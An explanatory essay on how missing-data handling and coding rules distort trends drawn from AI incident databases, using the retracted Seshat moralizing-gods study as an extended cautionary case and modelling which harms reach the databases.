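# How coding and missing-data choices shape conclusions drawn from AI incident databases

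## What AI incident databases record and the ways a value can be missing

An AI incident database is a public collection of reports about harm involving artificial intelligence, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, a wrongful arrest after a false face match, or a scam using a cloned voice. Volunteers, editors or software gather the reports, mostly from the news, and sort them into searchable entries. Similar databases exist in aviation and computer security, and all are kept in the hope that people who can look up past failures will repeat fewer of them.

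People also chart the number of entries per year and treat the trend as evidence about whether AI does more harm than it used to. *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) is a chart of this kind on the website Our World in Data. Its counts come from one incident database by way of the AI Index, a statistical report from Stanford University. Such counts can rise because harms increase, but also because reporters take more interest, because an editor adds more entries than usual, or because of how someone chose to handle missing values.

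### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident and write the entry, called a record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026. By mid-November the newest ID number on the site was 1828, but this is not an exact count because editors retire duplicates. Much of this work depends on the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom the database credits with 902 new incidents.

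The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of articles with AI-related tags. Language models then classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet caused harm. On December 5, 2026, AIM listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards together. This total can't be read as a count of incidents, because earlier in the year Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of the 14,530 entries were hazards.

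Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). According to the OECD catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It is now an open spreadsheet to which anyone can submit entries, which are reviewed before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that AIAAIC had 905 entries and AIID had 657 on May 5, 2024. An undated notice by Jeremy Singer-Vine, reposted by beSpacific as *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, puts the AIAAIC total above 1,000.

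The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to code again the reports behind 1,600 AIID incidents. Coding means turning what a source says into fixed values, such as a harm type or a severity score. Because the tracker gathers no reports of its own, its charts and AIID's are not independent evidence, and any agreement between them is mostly due to the shared reports.

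### From a bus crash to a bar in a chart

At 11:31 a.m. on November 9, 2026, the opening day of a trial service in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. The bus was carrying six passengers, an operator and a safety officer. The city suspended the service. The crash is Incident 1825 in AIID, and it is a good one to follow because it was undramatic.

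The crash could enter a database only after someone made it public. The city government did so by posting a notice on its website with the time, the place and the number of passengers. An operator on private land might have had no reason to publish one.

Next, an editor had to decide that the notice described an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. A collision by an automated vehicle ordinarily qualifies even if no one is injured. If the rule required an injury, Incident 1825 would not be in the database. Inclusion rules differ between databases. In AIM, a language model would make the decision,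 and only if a news outlet in the Event Registry feed had covered the crash, since AIM does not yet draw on city notices.

Databases also differ in how they handle later reports of the same event. Toyooka promised to announce the cause once it knew. Under the AIID rules, that announcement joins the existing record as another report. AIM attaches new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so AIM could record the scraped wall twice.

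The editor also had to pick a date. Atherton and McGregor prefer the day of the event. If nobody can establish that day, the editor uses the date of the earliest known harm, then the date a lawsuit was filed, then the source's publication date. The bus incident was easy to date, but an ongoing harm is harder. An incident can also enter the database years after it happened. Incident 1476, a wrongful arrest in Maryland, is dated June 2021 but entered the database in the spring or summer of 2026.

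AIID editors then start coding the incident by naming the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker adds its own codes by sending two requests per incident to a language model. In the first, the model summarizes the reports, lists the harms it finds and assigns risk categories. In the second, it rates the severity of the listed harms under ten headings, such as physical harm, property damage and financial loss. The second request leaves out the commentary in the original reports because Mylius found that it led to misclassifications. That seems reasonable, but it also means that a harm the model misses in the first request is unlikely to appear in the second.

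Finally, the analyst drawing the chart has to choose which records to include, which day's copy of the database to use and which date decides the year. Counting by incident date adds the Maryland arrest to the 2021 total, five years after it happened, while counting by date of entry adds it to the 2026 total. A few records can't be assigned to a year. Incident 1552, a fatal Texas crash involving a Tesla, has no date in the list that Atherton (2026) published in *AI Incident Roundup*.

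### Absent, unknown and unrecorded

In the Toyooka notice, the city wrote that no passengers or crew were injured. Injury is therefore *absent*, meaning there is evidence that it did not occur. Under "cause of accident," the city wrote that the cause was unknown and under investigation, so the cause is *unknown* because it cannot be determined from the source.

Suppose another self-driving bus clipped a wall that same week, and the operator had it repainted and told no one. That collision would be an *unrecorded event*. Unlike an unknown value, it leaves no blank in the database, so you can't count the missing rows as you can count the unknown cells.

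In a bar chart of injuries per year, a crash with no injuries and a crash nobody recorded both add nothing to the bar. A crash where nobody knows whether anyone was hurt usually adds nothing either, so the three cases can look identical.

Some coding schemes record unknowns explicitly. *CSETv0*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built for the AI Incident Database (AIID), has a severity value called "Unclear/unknown." Its page lists 16 records under that value and 46 under "Negligible." For people and companies, however, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to use a generic "Unknown" tag, and to enter a supported role instead (such as "scammers") or leave the name out. This is sensible for searching, since a tag that groups every unidentified company together is uninformative. But an empty cell can then mean either that an editor looked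 and found nothing or that no editor looked.

A low score can be ambiguous in the same way. According to the harm-severity page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident has scored above 1 for direct environmental damage, on a scale from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). AI incidents may almost never damage the environment directly, or news stories about deepfakes and chatbots may not discuss the environment, in which case a 1 sometimes means that information is missing. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

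Kosovo is the clearest case of events going unrecorded. Around an election there in 2026, Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos, started reading the local press and worked backward in time. The records from that summer therefore include a cluster of Kosovo incidents, some dating from 2025. Local outlets had covered these incidents, but AIID had not previously recorded them, so a chart of Kosovo's 2025 incidents drawn from AIID in April 2026 would differ from one drawn in August. Atherton states that such clusters do not measure how often harms occurred.

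### Why the value is missing

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing, using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Suppose a health survey asks people how much alcohol they drink, and some leave the question blank.

If the printer left page four out of a random batch of survey forms, the answers on that page are *missing completely at random*, because the blanks have nothing to do with the people who received those forms. The survey has fewer answers than planned, but the ones it has are a fair sample.

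Suppose instead that older people skip the question more often because the form is long, and that among people of the same age, those who skip it drink as much as those who answer. Then the answers are *missing at random*. The name is misleading, because the blanks do follow a pattern. It means that the chance of a blank depends only on things the survey did observe, in this case age. A plain average will overrepresent younger people, but you can correct it by averaging within each age group and then weighting each group by its share of everyone surveyed.

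Or perhaps heavy drinkers leave the question blank because they would rather not say. The answers are then *missing not at random*, which means that the chance of a blank depends on the missing answer itself, even among people of the same age. Weighting by age will not correct the average, because within every age group the people who answered drink less than the people who didn't.

The survey forms can't show whether the blanks are missing at random or missing not at random. They can cast doubt on the printer explanation, for example if most of the blanks come from people over seventy, but distinguishing between the other two explanations would require the answers that nobody gave. Researchers therefore have to argue for one or the other from outside knowledge, and other people can reasonably disagree.

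In AI incident data, a blank about injury could mean either that someone was hurt or that nobody was. A reporter who learns that nobody was hurt may not mention it, in which case blanks mostly mean "no." A confidential settlement between a company and a family also leaves a blank, but that one more likely means "yes." Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the value is missing not at random.

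### Four ways to treat a blank

Here are ten invented incidents. The question is what share of them involved a physical injury.

| Case | System | Was anyone injured? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle | Yes |
| 2 | Vehicle | Yes |
| 3 | Vehicle | Yes |
| 4 | Vehicle | No |
| 5 | Chatbot | Yes |
| 6 | Chatbot | No |
| 7 | Chatbot | No |
| 8 | Chatbot | Unknown |
| 9 | Chatbot | Unknown |
| 10 | Chatbot | Unknown |

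An analyst can *drop* the blanks. Seven cases remain, four of them with injuries, and the answer is 57%.

An analyst can *code the blanks as zero*, which treats unknown as absent. The result is then four injuries in ten cases, or 40%. Researchers who studied moralizing gods in past societies treated their unknowns this way, and a long dispute followed.

Or the analyst can *impute*, which means filling in the missing values from a stated statistical model. A very simple model gives each unknown chatbot case the injury rate of the known chatbot cases, one in three. Three blanks at one third each add one expected injury, for a total of five in ten, or 50%. (In practice statisticians often fill in the blanks many times with random draws and carry the differences between runs into the margin of error. This is multiple imputation.)

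The remaining option is to *report bounds*. The share is 40% if all three unknowns are "no" and 70% if all three are "yes," so the analyst reports that range rather than a single figure.

All of these calculations are correct, but they differ because each one except the bounds depends on an assumption about why the values are missing. Dropping the blanks gives a fair answer if the values are missing completely at random. That looks a little doubtful here because all three blanks are for chatbots, though chance alone would produce that pattern one time in six. Imputing by system type works if the values are missing at random within each type. Coding the blanks as zero works only if a blank means that nobody was hurt. The bounds need no such assumption, but their range is so wide that it may not answer the question.

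The same arithmetic applies to the CSET severity scores. Of the 99 records across the five listed values, six are "Severe." If the unknowns are dropped, 7% of incidents are severe. If they are kept, the share is between 6% (none of them severe) and 22% (all of them severe).

Coding unknown values as zero can also create false trends. Suppose half of all incidents involve an injury every year, and the unknown values are spread at random. In an early year, when reports contain little detail, 60% of the values are unknown, so an analyst who codes them as zero finds injuries in 20% of incidents. Some years later, reports are more detailed and only 20% of the values are unknown, so the analyst finds injuries in 40%. The injury rate appears to have doubled only because the sources recorded more.

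### What a yearly count is made of

All of that concerns blanks inside records. For unrecorded events there is no cell to fill in, so the reasoning has to start from the count itself. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use does harm, and how likely a harm is to come to light. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

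Exposure is the amount of use or contact in which a harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. The total number of harms is exposure times the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the number of records is that total times the share of harms that enters the database. This is true by definition as long as each record stands for one harm. Real databases do not always meet that condition. For example, AIID's Incident 1824 is a single record of a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

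If a system is used 10 million times a year and does harm once in every 10,000 uses, it causes 1,000 harms a year. If 10% of those harms reach the database one year and 20% the next, the number of recorded incidents doubles from 100 to 200, although the number of harms stays the same.

The trouble is that other histories give the same 200:

| | Uses | Harms per 10,000 uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
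|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Better reporting | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| A more dangerous system | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| A safer system, far more use | 40 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

A regulator would want to respond to these rows very differently, but the bar in the chart is the same height in all of them. More careful counting can't tell them apart, because one number can't determine three. If you knew that the share recorded had stayed constant, you could at least read the change in the count as a change in total harm, whatever the share was. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more trustworthy than absolute numbers. But the share has to actually be constant, and a single editor's decision to read the Kosovo press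 is enough to change it for a whole country.

Dividing by exposure would help with the rest, and Atherton and McGregor advise against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company has one. The OECD offers a substitute on the front page of AIM, where readers can view incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events. The OECD notes that this percentage has gone down, even though incidents and hazards seem to be getting more media attention. The measure usefully corrects for the general growth of AI news but not for growth in use, since people can have a billion more conversations with a chatbot without anyone writing an article about it.

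## The moralizing-gods dispute, where unknown was analysed as absent

A well-documented case of missing data being treated as absence comes from the study of religion. Scholars have long argued over why so many large societies have gods who care how people treat each other. According to the moralizing gods hypothesis (also called the Big Gods hypothesis), belief in such gods helped societies grow large, because strangers who think a god is watching are less likely to cheat one another. If that is right, moralizing gods should appear before the period of fastest growth.

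Whitehouse, François and colleagues reported the reverse in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019). They retracted the paper two years later, and the argument over what their data can support continues.

### The grid and the claim

The data came from Seshat: Global History Databank, a project that codes historical scholarship into standard values a computer can analyse. The Seshat team chose three areas in each of ten parts of the world and published the list of 30 before they began collecting data. For each area they asked which society occupied it at 100-year intervals (100 CE, 200 CE and so on), going back as far as the scholarship allowed, in some places about 10,000 years. This fixed grid of places and centuries covers 414 societies.

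For each society, the coders filled in 51 variables on social complexity, such as population, territory, levels of hierarchy and the use of money. The team condensed these into one score from 0 (Illinois around 400 BCE) to 1 (Qing China around 1900). Four more variables covered religion. One was for belief in a high god who made or governs the cosmos and enforces human morality. The other three were for belief that supernatural forces, including impersonal ones such as karma, punish people who are unfair, fail to reciprocate or betray their group. The team counted a society with any of the four as having moralizing gods.

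Whitehouse and colleagues then lined up the areas so that year zero was the century in which moralizing gods first appeared. They compared the growth of complexity over equal periods before and after year zero, from one century up to 2,000 years in steps of a century. In the twelve areas with scores on both sides of year zero, complexity grew more than five times as fast before the gods appeared as it did afterward. In ten of the twelve, the gods appeared within a century of the society passing a complexity score of 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues called such societies megasocieties and suggested that moralizing gods might help to hold an existing empire together without having helped to build it.

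The analysis included 16 robustness checks that varied the complexity measure, the length of the time window, the definition of a moralizing god and the dating. The result held in all of them, but none changed how the analysis handled unknown values.

### What became of the unknowns

Seshat's coders can mark a feature as present, absent or unknown, or as "inferred present" or "inferred absent" where the evidence is indirect. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues re-examined these original values and the analysis code in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (*Nature*, 2021). The statistical tests used 801 observations, each covering one area in one century. The coders had marked moralizing gods as unknown or suspected unknown in 490 of them (61%). Another 12 were known absences, and the remaining 299 were presences.

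The code then treated the unknowns as absences. In the regression, which estimates how the chance of moralizing gods changes with complexity, one line replaced every missing value with a zero. Of the 502 zeros in the regression, 490 had started out as unknowns. The before-and-after comparison also treated unknowns as absences. It took the earliest century in which moralizing gods were known to be present as their first appearance, so every earlier century counted as a time without them. Whitehouse and colleagues did not mention any of this in the paper, but they had published the code, and the critics found it there.

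They had handled gaps in the complexity variables carefully, with 20 rounds of multiple imputation, but for the gods they may have followed an older coding convention. Their high-god variable came from the Ethnographic Atlas, an anthropological catalogue whose lowest category for that variable is "absent or not reported," which gives two very different situations the same value.

Replacing unknowns with zeros distorted the results so much because the unknowns were concentrated in small societies. Of the 390 observations with a complexity score below 0.4, only eight had any information about moralizing gods. Once the other 382 became zeros, small societies appeared to have almost no moralizing gods and large ones nearly always appeared to have them, whatever people in the small societies had believed. The true share of these 390 observations with moralizing gods could be 2% or less if every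 unknown was an absence, or 98% or more if every unknown was a presence.

Reading every unknown as absent also implies something strange about how evidence survives. If no unrecorded society had moralizing gods, then every society that had them must be recorded (P(present | unrecorded) = 0 implies P(recorded | present) = 1). A South American people without writing would be certain to leave evidence of its moralizing gods, while a neighboring people without such gods could leave no record. Beheim and colleagues make this argument in the supplement to their accepted manuscript, *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*.

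They also compared the zeros with what anthropologists have reported. The 2019 regression implies that moralizing gods appear in about 2% of cases among societies below the median complexity score. In a database of Austronesian societies, 27 of the 74 with simple political organization (36%) had them. The definitions differ somewhat, and many anthropologists worked after missionaries had arrived, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

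### Redoing the analysis

Beheim and colleagues first refitted the regression without the 490 unknowns, and the sharp rise at a million people disappeared. At a complexity score of 0.4, the probability of moralizing gods was almost zero in the 2019 model and more than half in the new one. From the new model, they estimated that moralizing gods had emerged about 960 years before their first appearance in Seshat, with a standard error of 210 years.

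I would not put much weight on that date.

Of the 311 known values, 299 (96%) are presences and 12 are absences, partly because the rule for coding an absence was strict. Coders needed a description of the society's beliefs in which all four religious variables were absent. A model fitted to these values will predict moralizing gods almost anywhere, including in small societies for which there is very little information. The critics also had to remove the part of the model that used each area's previous centuries, because almost no area changes from absent to present once unknowns are no longer counted as absences.

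They also filled the gaps at random, once with 96% presences to match the known values, and once with half presences and half absences. Neither version produced a jump at a million people. Random values contain no information about what a Neolithic village believed, so these runs are not evidence that the gods came first. They do show that the million-person threshold came from coding unknown values as absent.

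The third reanalysis kept the original method but moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century, the smallest step the data allow. This reversed the result, with complexity growing faster after the gods appeared than before. The Deccan, in India, shows how a single century could matter so much in data spanning millennia. Its recorded population is 20,000 in 400 BCE, 18 million a century later and 20,000 again a century after that, because an empire had conquered it and the coders gave it the empire's population, complexity and religion for that one century. Its complexity score goes from 0.31 to 0.88 and back to 0.31.

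The 2019 analysis dated the first moralizing gods to the century of conquest, which put the leap of 0.57 in the "before" column and the drop of 0.57 in the "after" column. Dating the gods one century earlier moves the leap to the "after" column. Two other areas, the Kachi Plain and Sogdiana, also acquired moralizing gods by conquest, and three more acquired them from missionaries, who often brought writing and other things that raise the complexity score. Beheim and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that their one-century shift benefits from this quirk, as the original analysis did in the opposite direction.

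The fairer test therefore leaves those six areas out. The table combines the results from the published critique and the manuscript supplement.

| Areas | Date of first moralizing gods | Growth compared over 700 years each side | Growth compared over 2,000 years each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | As recorded | Faster before | Faster before |
| All 12 | 100 years earlier | Faster after | Faster after |
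| All 12 | 300 years earlier | Faster after | Faster after |
| Six without conquest or mission | As recorded | No clear difference | Faster before |
| Six without conquest or mission | 100 years earlier | No clear difference | Faster before |
| Six without conquest or mission | 300 years earlier | Faster after | Faster after |

In the six remaining areas, a small sample for a question about world history, the original finding holds with a one-century error over the long window but fails over the short one. With a three-century error, it reverses in both. The critics also objected that the test treats overlapping windows from the same area as independent evidence, which makes every "faster" in the table look more certain than it is.

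The first version of the critique, from 2019, was titled *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies*, with a warning about data quality attached. The published title claimed only that the treatment of missing data had determined the conclusions, which the evidence supports much better.

### Writing and the first appearance

Whether three centuries is a plausible error depends on how a belief becomes a data point. People have to hold the belief, someone has to write it down in enough detail, the text has to survive, scholars have to find and decipher it, and a Seshat coder has to come across their work. Unless someone misreads a source, a failure at any step can only make the recorded date later than the true one. Beheim and colleagues call this forward bias. It affects estimates of social complexity less, because archaeologists can infer a good deal about a society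 from its buildings and coins.

Shamash, the Mesopotamian sun god, shows how long the delay could be. Seshat's coders marked him as active from about 2250 BCE, when he first appears in writing, but images of him date from at least five centuries earlier. Nobody can tell from the images alone whether people thought he punished wrongdoing.

Whitehouse and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They pointed out that writing came before moralizing gods in nine of the 12 areas, by 400 years on average, so people wrote for long periods without leaving any sign of such gods. This is their best evidence, since finding no sign of these gods is a stronger indication of their absence in a literate society than in one without writing. How much stronger depends on what people were writing about, and on the dates. On the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, writing appears around 2500 BCE, disappears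 for the next two societies in the data and returns around 300 BCE, in the same century as moralizing gods.

Hawaii is the critics' clearest example. In the 2019 data, moralizing gods first appear there when Europeans arrive and write the local beliefs down. Ethnographic reconstructions suggest that, well before then, Hawaiians believed in spirits who punished moral wrongs. Hawaii was not among the 12 areas in the before-and-after comparison, so correcting it would not have changed that result, but it shows how unknown values were analysed as absent. The Seshat team has since conceded the point in a reply to commentators, *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), which lists Hawaii as having some moralizing supernatural punishment from 1000 CE, centuries before European contact.

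### Retraction and recoding

At first the Seshat team defended the zeros. In a 2019 response quoted by Beheim and colleagues, the team said it had looked for the earliest direct evidence of moralizing gods and treated the beliefs as absent before that. The team thought this reasonable because the evidence generally appeared later than writing did.

They retracted the paper in 2021. In their retraction note, as Turchin and colleagues quote it, they accept that they should have labeled moralizing gods "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the dataset, instead of entering "unknown" and converting it to zero during the analysis. They concede that the procedure was wrong but defend much of the substance. In their view, the historians they consulted often had grounds to think that moralizing gods were absent, and the coders had entered the wrong value.

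If the labels were wrong, the remedy was to go back and assign them properly, with reasons, and the team did so. They produced 210 pages of narrative and 219 pages of tables justifying their codes. Seshat's *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward Reviewed Data Tables* show how this works for Latium, the area around Rome:

- Was morality the gods' main concern? The coders entered "inferred absent" for 3600 to 510 BCE, "absent" from 509 BCE, a mixed value while Christianity was spreading, and "present" from 395 CE.
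- Did the gods punish the guilty individual? Here they entered "inferred present" from 3600 BCE, because oath formulas across the Indo-European languages suggest an old belief that gods punish oath-breakers.
- Did punishment come after death? They left this "unknown" until 264 BCE.

This is much better than filling in zeros with a line of code, because critics can challenge the reason given for each value. Some of the reasons are questionable. For example, Roman laws written some three thousand years later are weak evidence for or against belief in moralizing gods in Copper Age Latium.

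*Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) then redid the study with an expanded database and a new statistical method. It again found that the largest increases in complexity came before Big Gods, and that Big Gods did not contribute to them. A companion paper, first posted as *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), replaced the single yes-or-no value with ten variables. Its main result is that warfare, and the resources to sustain it, drove both social complexity and moralizing religion, so the two go together without either causing the other.

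According to Turchin and colleagues, however, the redone study dated when moralizing punishment became a *primary* concern of a religion, whereas the 2019 paper dated its first appearance in any form. The recoded data give rather different dates for first appearance. The 2019 paper dated moralizing gods in Latium to around 500 BCE, in the form of Roman gods who punished oath-breakers. The Seshat team now infers the same kind of belief there from 3600 BCE. In Sogdiana, in Central Asia, the first sign moved from the Persian conquest back to 2000 BCE. Both shifts are far larger than the 300 years the critics tried.

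The team answers that some moralizing punishment does exist in small societies, but that this does not change their conclusions because they also tested graded measures. Of the indigenous religions in the areas they studied, they judged that nine had no moralizing punishment, 16 had a limited amount and two had a lot, and they left four undecided for lack of evidence or agreement. This fits the view that weak forms are old and widespread and strong forms arrive late. Some supporters of the Big Gods hypothesis now also describe moralizing religion as a matter of degree, so part of the remaining disagreement is about how much moralizing a god has to do to count.

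Other critics were not persuaded. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) called the question unresolved in the full title of *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, and accused the Seshat team of replacing most of the missing values with "inferred absent," which would repeat the old mistake under a new name. Turchin and colleagues replied that Purzycki and colleagues had not consulted the written justifications, and that the team had kept "unknown" where information was lacking, as with the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta. That answers the charge that the relabeling was wholesale. The harder question is how much an expert's inference about a society without writing adds to the earlier assumption of absence.

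### Who had checked the codes

Answering that requires some trust in the experts, and historians had already questioned how Seshat used them. Whitehouse and colleagues had written that the religious variables needed expert input "every step of the way." In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues found that, in the public data, 63% of the societies had no named expert reviewer for any of their values, and only 13% had a named reviewer for both the social complexity variables and the religion and ritual variables.

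Vesna Wallace, a scholar of Buddhism, was credited with the most reviewing work, covering 49 societies from Mongolia to Cambodia. She told the historians that she had taken no part in coding, reviewing or recommending sources. After the historians wrote to the Seshat team, the credits on the website changed to say only that she had verified key data about earliest appearances, although the team had described that version of the data as frozen.

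Slingerland and colleagues also found that coders had copied values forward from earlier societies to later ones. For the Middle Yellow River Valley in China, 110 values rested on 16 separate observations. Coders used one scholar's remark about a ritual of the Shang dynasty, which ended in the 11th century BCE, to set the ritual frequency for every later society up to the Ming, some 2,500 years on. Of the societies marked unknown for the high-god variable, 106 had no source for that judgment and only 20 had one. Without a source, readers could not tell whether specialists had looked and found no answer or nobody had looked. In the Yellow River data, coders entered "unknown" for centuries from which historians have treatises on supernatural punishment.

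These historians work on a rival project, the Database of Religious History, as do six of the researchers who wrote the Beheim critique. The historians' corrections do not all matter equally. They argued, for example, that Seshat had missed moralizing gods in Susiana, in Iran, by almost two thousand years. But the 2019 paper already dated moralizing gods there to around 2200 BCE, based on belief in Shamash, so the error could affect only the version of the analysis restricted to high gods. The correction for Shang China is more serious, because it concerns the only case in the 12 areas where moralizing gods were recorded as known to be absent before they first appeared. That coding rested on the opinion of one specialist, and two other eminent specialists disagree with him.

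The Seshat team changed its practice when it recoded the data. A review board settled each value in consultation with a specialist, and the team excluded two areas that lacked expert approval. Wallace is now one of the authors. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, a later reply to three critiques of the 2019 paper, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) repeated that they had set out to test the claim that moralizing gods were decisive and had found it wanting.

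Both sides now agree that converting unknowns to zeros was an error, and the 2019 data can't support a threshold at a million people. They still dispute whether moralizing gods or complex societies came first. The Seshat team has the more detailed evidence, and its claim that strongly moralizing religions came late seems plausible. Its critics are right that much of that evidence is inferred for small societies without writing.

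### How far the warning carries over to AI incidents

The same error can occur within an existing incident record. If no news story about a crash mentions whether anyone was hurt and an analyst codes it as "no injury," the analyst has manually replaced "unknown" with "absent," as the Seshat code did for 490 centuries.

Unreported harms differ from Seshat's missing data because Seshat's gaps were visible. The team had fixed the places and centuries in advance, so an area with no evidence still had a cell, marked "unknown." Critics could therefore calculate that 61% of the values were missing and see that the gaps clustered in small societies. An AI incident database has a row only when somebody has reported something, so nobody can tabulate which countries or kinds of system the missing harms come from.

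Suppose that 100 companies each run a chatbot for a year, and an incident database records harms in 30 different company-months. A Seshat-style grid would have 1,200 cells, 30 of them marked "harm." Someone would have to mark each of the other 1,170 "no harm" or "unknown." If all of them were unknown, the share of company-months with a harm could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The incident database has only the 30 rows, so calculating even that range would require a list of companies from another source.

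The databases also hold no records of systems that caused no harm. Seshat had only 12 known absences, which was too few, but its coding scheme allowed for them. The bus in Toyooka has an entry because it hit a wall, while a bus service that ran all month without incident has none. A before-and-after comparison like the one Whitehouse and colleagues attempted, for example of a chatbot's harms around an update, requires data on every month, including those without harm.

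Treating unknown as absent is harder to catch in an incident database than it was in Seshat, where anyone who read the code could find the line that converted one value to the other. A chart can show zero incidents of some type in 2019 without any such conversion, because the database has no rows to count. The reader then assumes that any harms that happened would have been recorded.

Forward bias is the part of the dispute that applies best to AI incident databases. The first record of a type of AI harm gives the latest date by which the harm had begun, just as the first text about a punishing god gives the latest date for the belief. Journalists and editors now record AI harms, as scribes and missionaries recorded beliefs in Hawaii. If a new kind of harm seems to appear soon after a newspaper starts covering it, the harm may have begun earlier.

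Gaps are also harder to repair in the AI Incident Database than in Seshat. Once the Seshat team accepted that its unknowns needed work, it had a list of cells to revisit, and specialists could argue over each one. The nearest equivalent in the AI Incident Database is Atherton's reading of the Kosovo press, which turned up incidents from the year before. Nothing in the database had indicated that records from Kosovo were missing, and nothing in it indicates where else records are missing.

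## Which harms become records and which do not

An incident database has no blank entries for the events it lacks, but you can work out which harms are likely to be missing by tracing how a harm becomes an entry. In an appendix to their framework, Mengesha and colleagues describe this process as a funnel with six filters. A harm must pass all six to be recorded, and some kinds of harm pass much more easily than others.

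### The six filters

1. Detection: someone has to be able to notice the harm. An applicant whom a hiring tool ranks low usually just never hears back. In Incident 1575, the company Eightfold's tools allegedly scored job applicants in secret.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognize that an AI system was involved. A wrongful arrest looks like ordinary bad police work until someone learns that it began with a face-recognition match.
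3. Recording: some trace of the harm has to exist and survive, such as a screenshot, a complaint or a police report. (This is not yet a record in the database.) In Incident 597, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The police never recovered any of the images, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) recount in *From Incidents to Insights*. The case became public because parents wrote letters and spoke up.
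4. Disclosure: the trace has to reach someone who will report it. A company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises companies to start by integrating their legal and engineering efforts. Governments also withhold incidents, for example those related to terrorism.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. AIID has a record of a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić that dates from 2023. It entered the database only in the spring of 2026, when Atherton was searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents that editors had missed.
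6. Scope: the report has to satisfy the database's inclusion rules.

Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for the filters, so the rates below are invented. The example starts with 1,000 chatbot failures of the kind that users post online and 1,000 cases in which a biased credit score led a lender to refuse someone a loan. Each percentage is the share of harms that pass a filter, out of those that reach it.

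| Filter | Chatbot failures that pass | Left of 1,000 | Biased credit scores that pass | Left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 900 | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 90% | 810 | 40% | 200 |
| Recording | 90% | 729 | 50% | 100 |
| Disclosure | 90% | 656 | 20% | 20 |
| Capture | 50% | 328 | 25% | 5 |
| Scope | 90% | 295 | 80% | 4 |

Each harm happened 1,000 times, but the chatbot failures produce about 74 times as many records as the credit scores. The difference is this large because the gaps at the filters multiply. The widest single gap, at disclosure, is 4.5 to one.

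The number of records changes in proportion to the share of harms that pass each filter. For example, if a newspaper investigation raised the disclosure rate for biased credit scores from 20% to 60%, the number of records would triple.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 there were about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. When they searched AIID for the same harm, they found 12 matching records, six of which described individual people. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, but it would have to be several orders of magnitude too high to account for the difference. These conversations are private, and usually nobody else learns of one unless the person comes to physical harm.

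### Who sends in the reports

AIID depends on a small group of people to submit reports. By the spring of 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, most of them news articles. Of these submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named people, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent a single report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most prolific were current or former editors.

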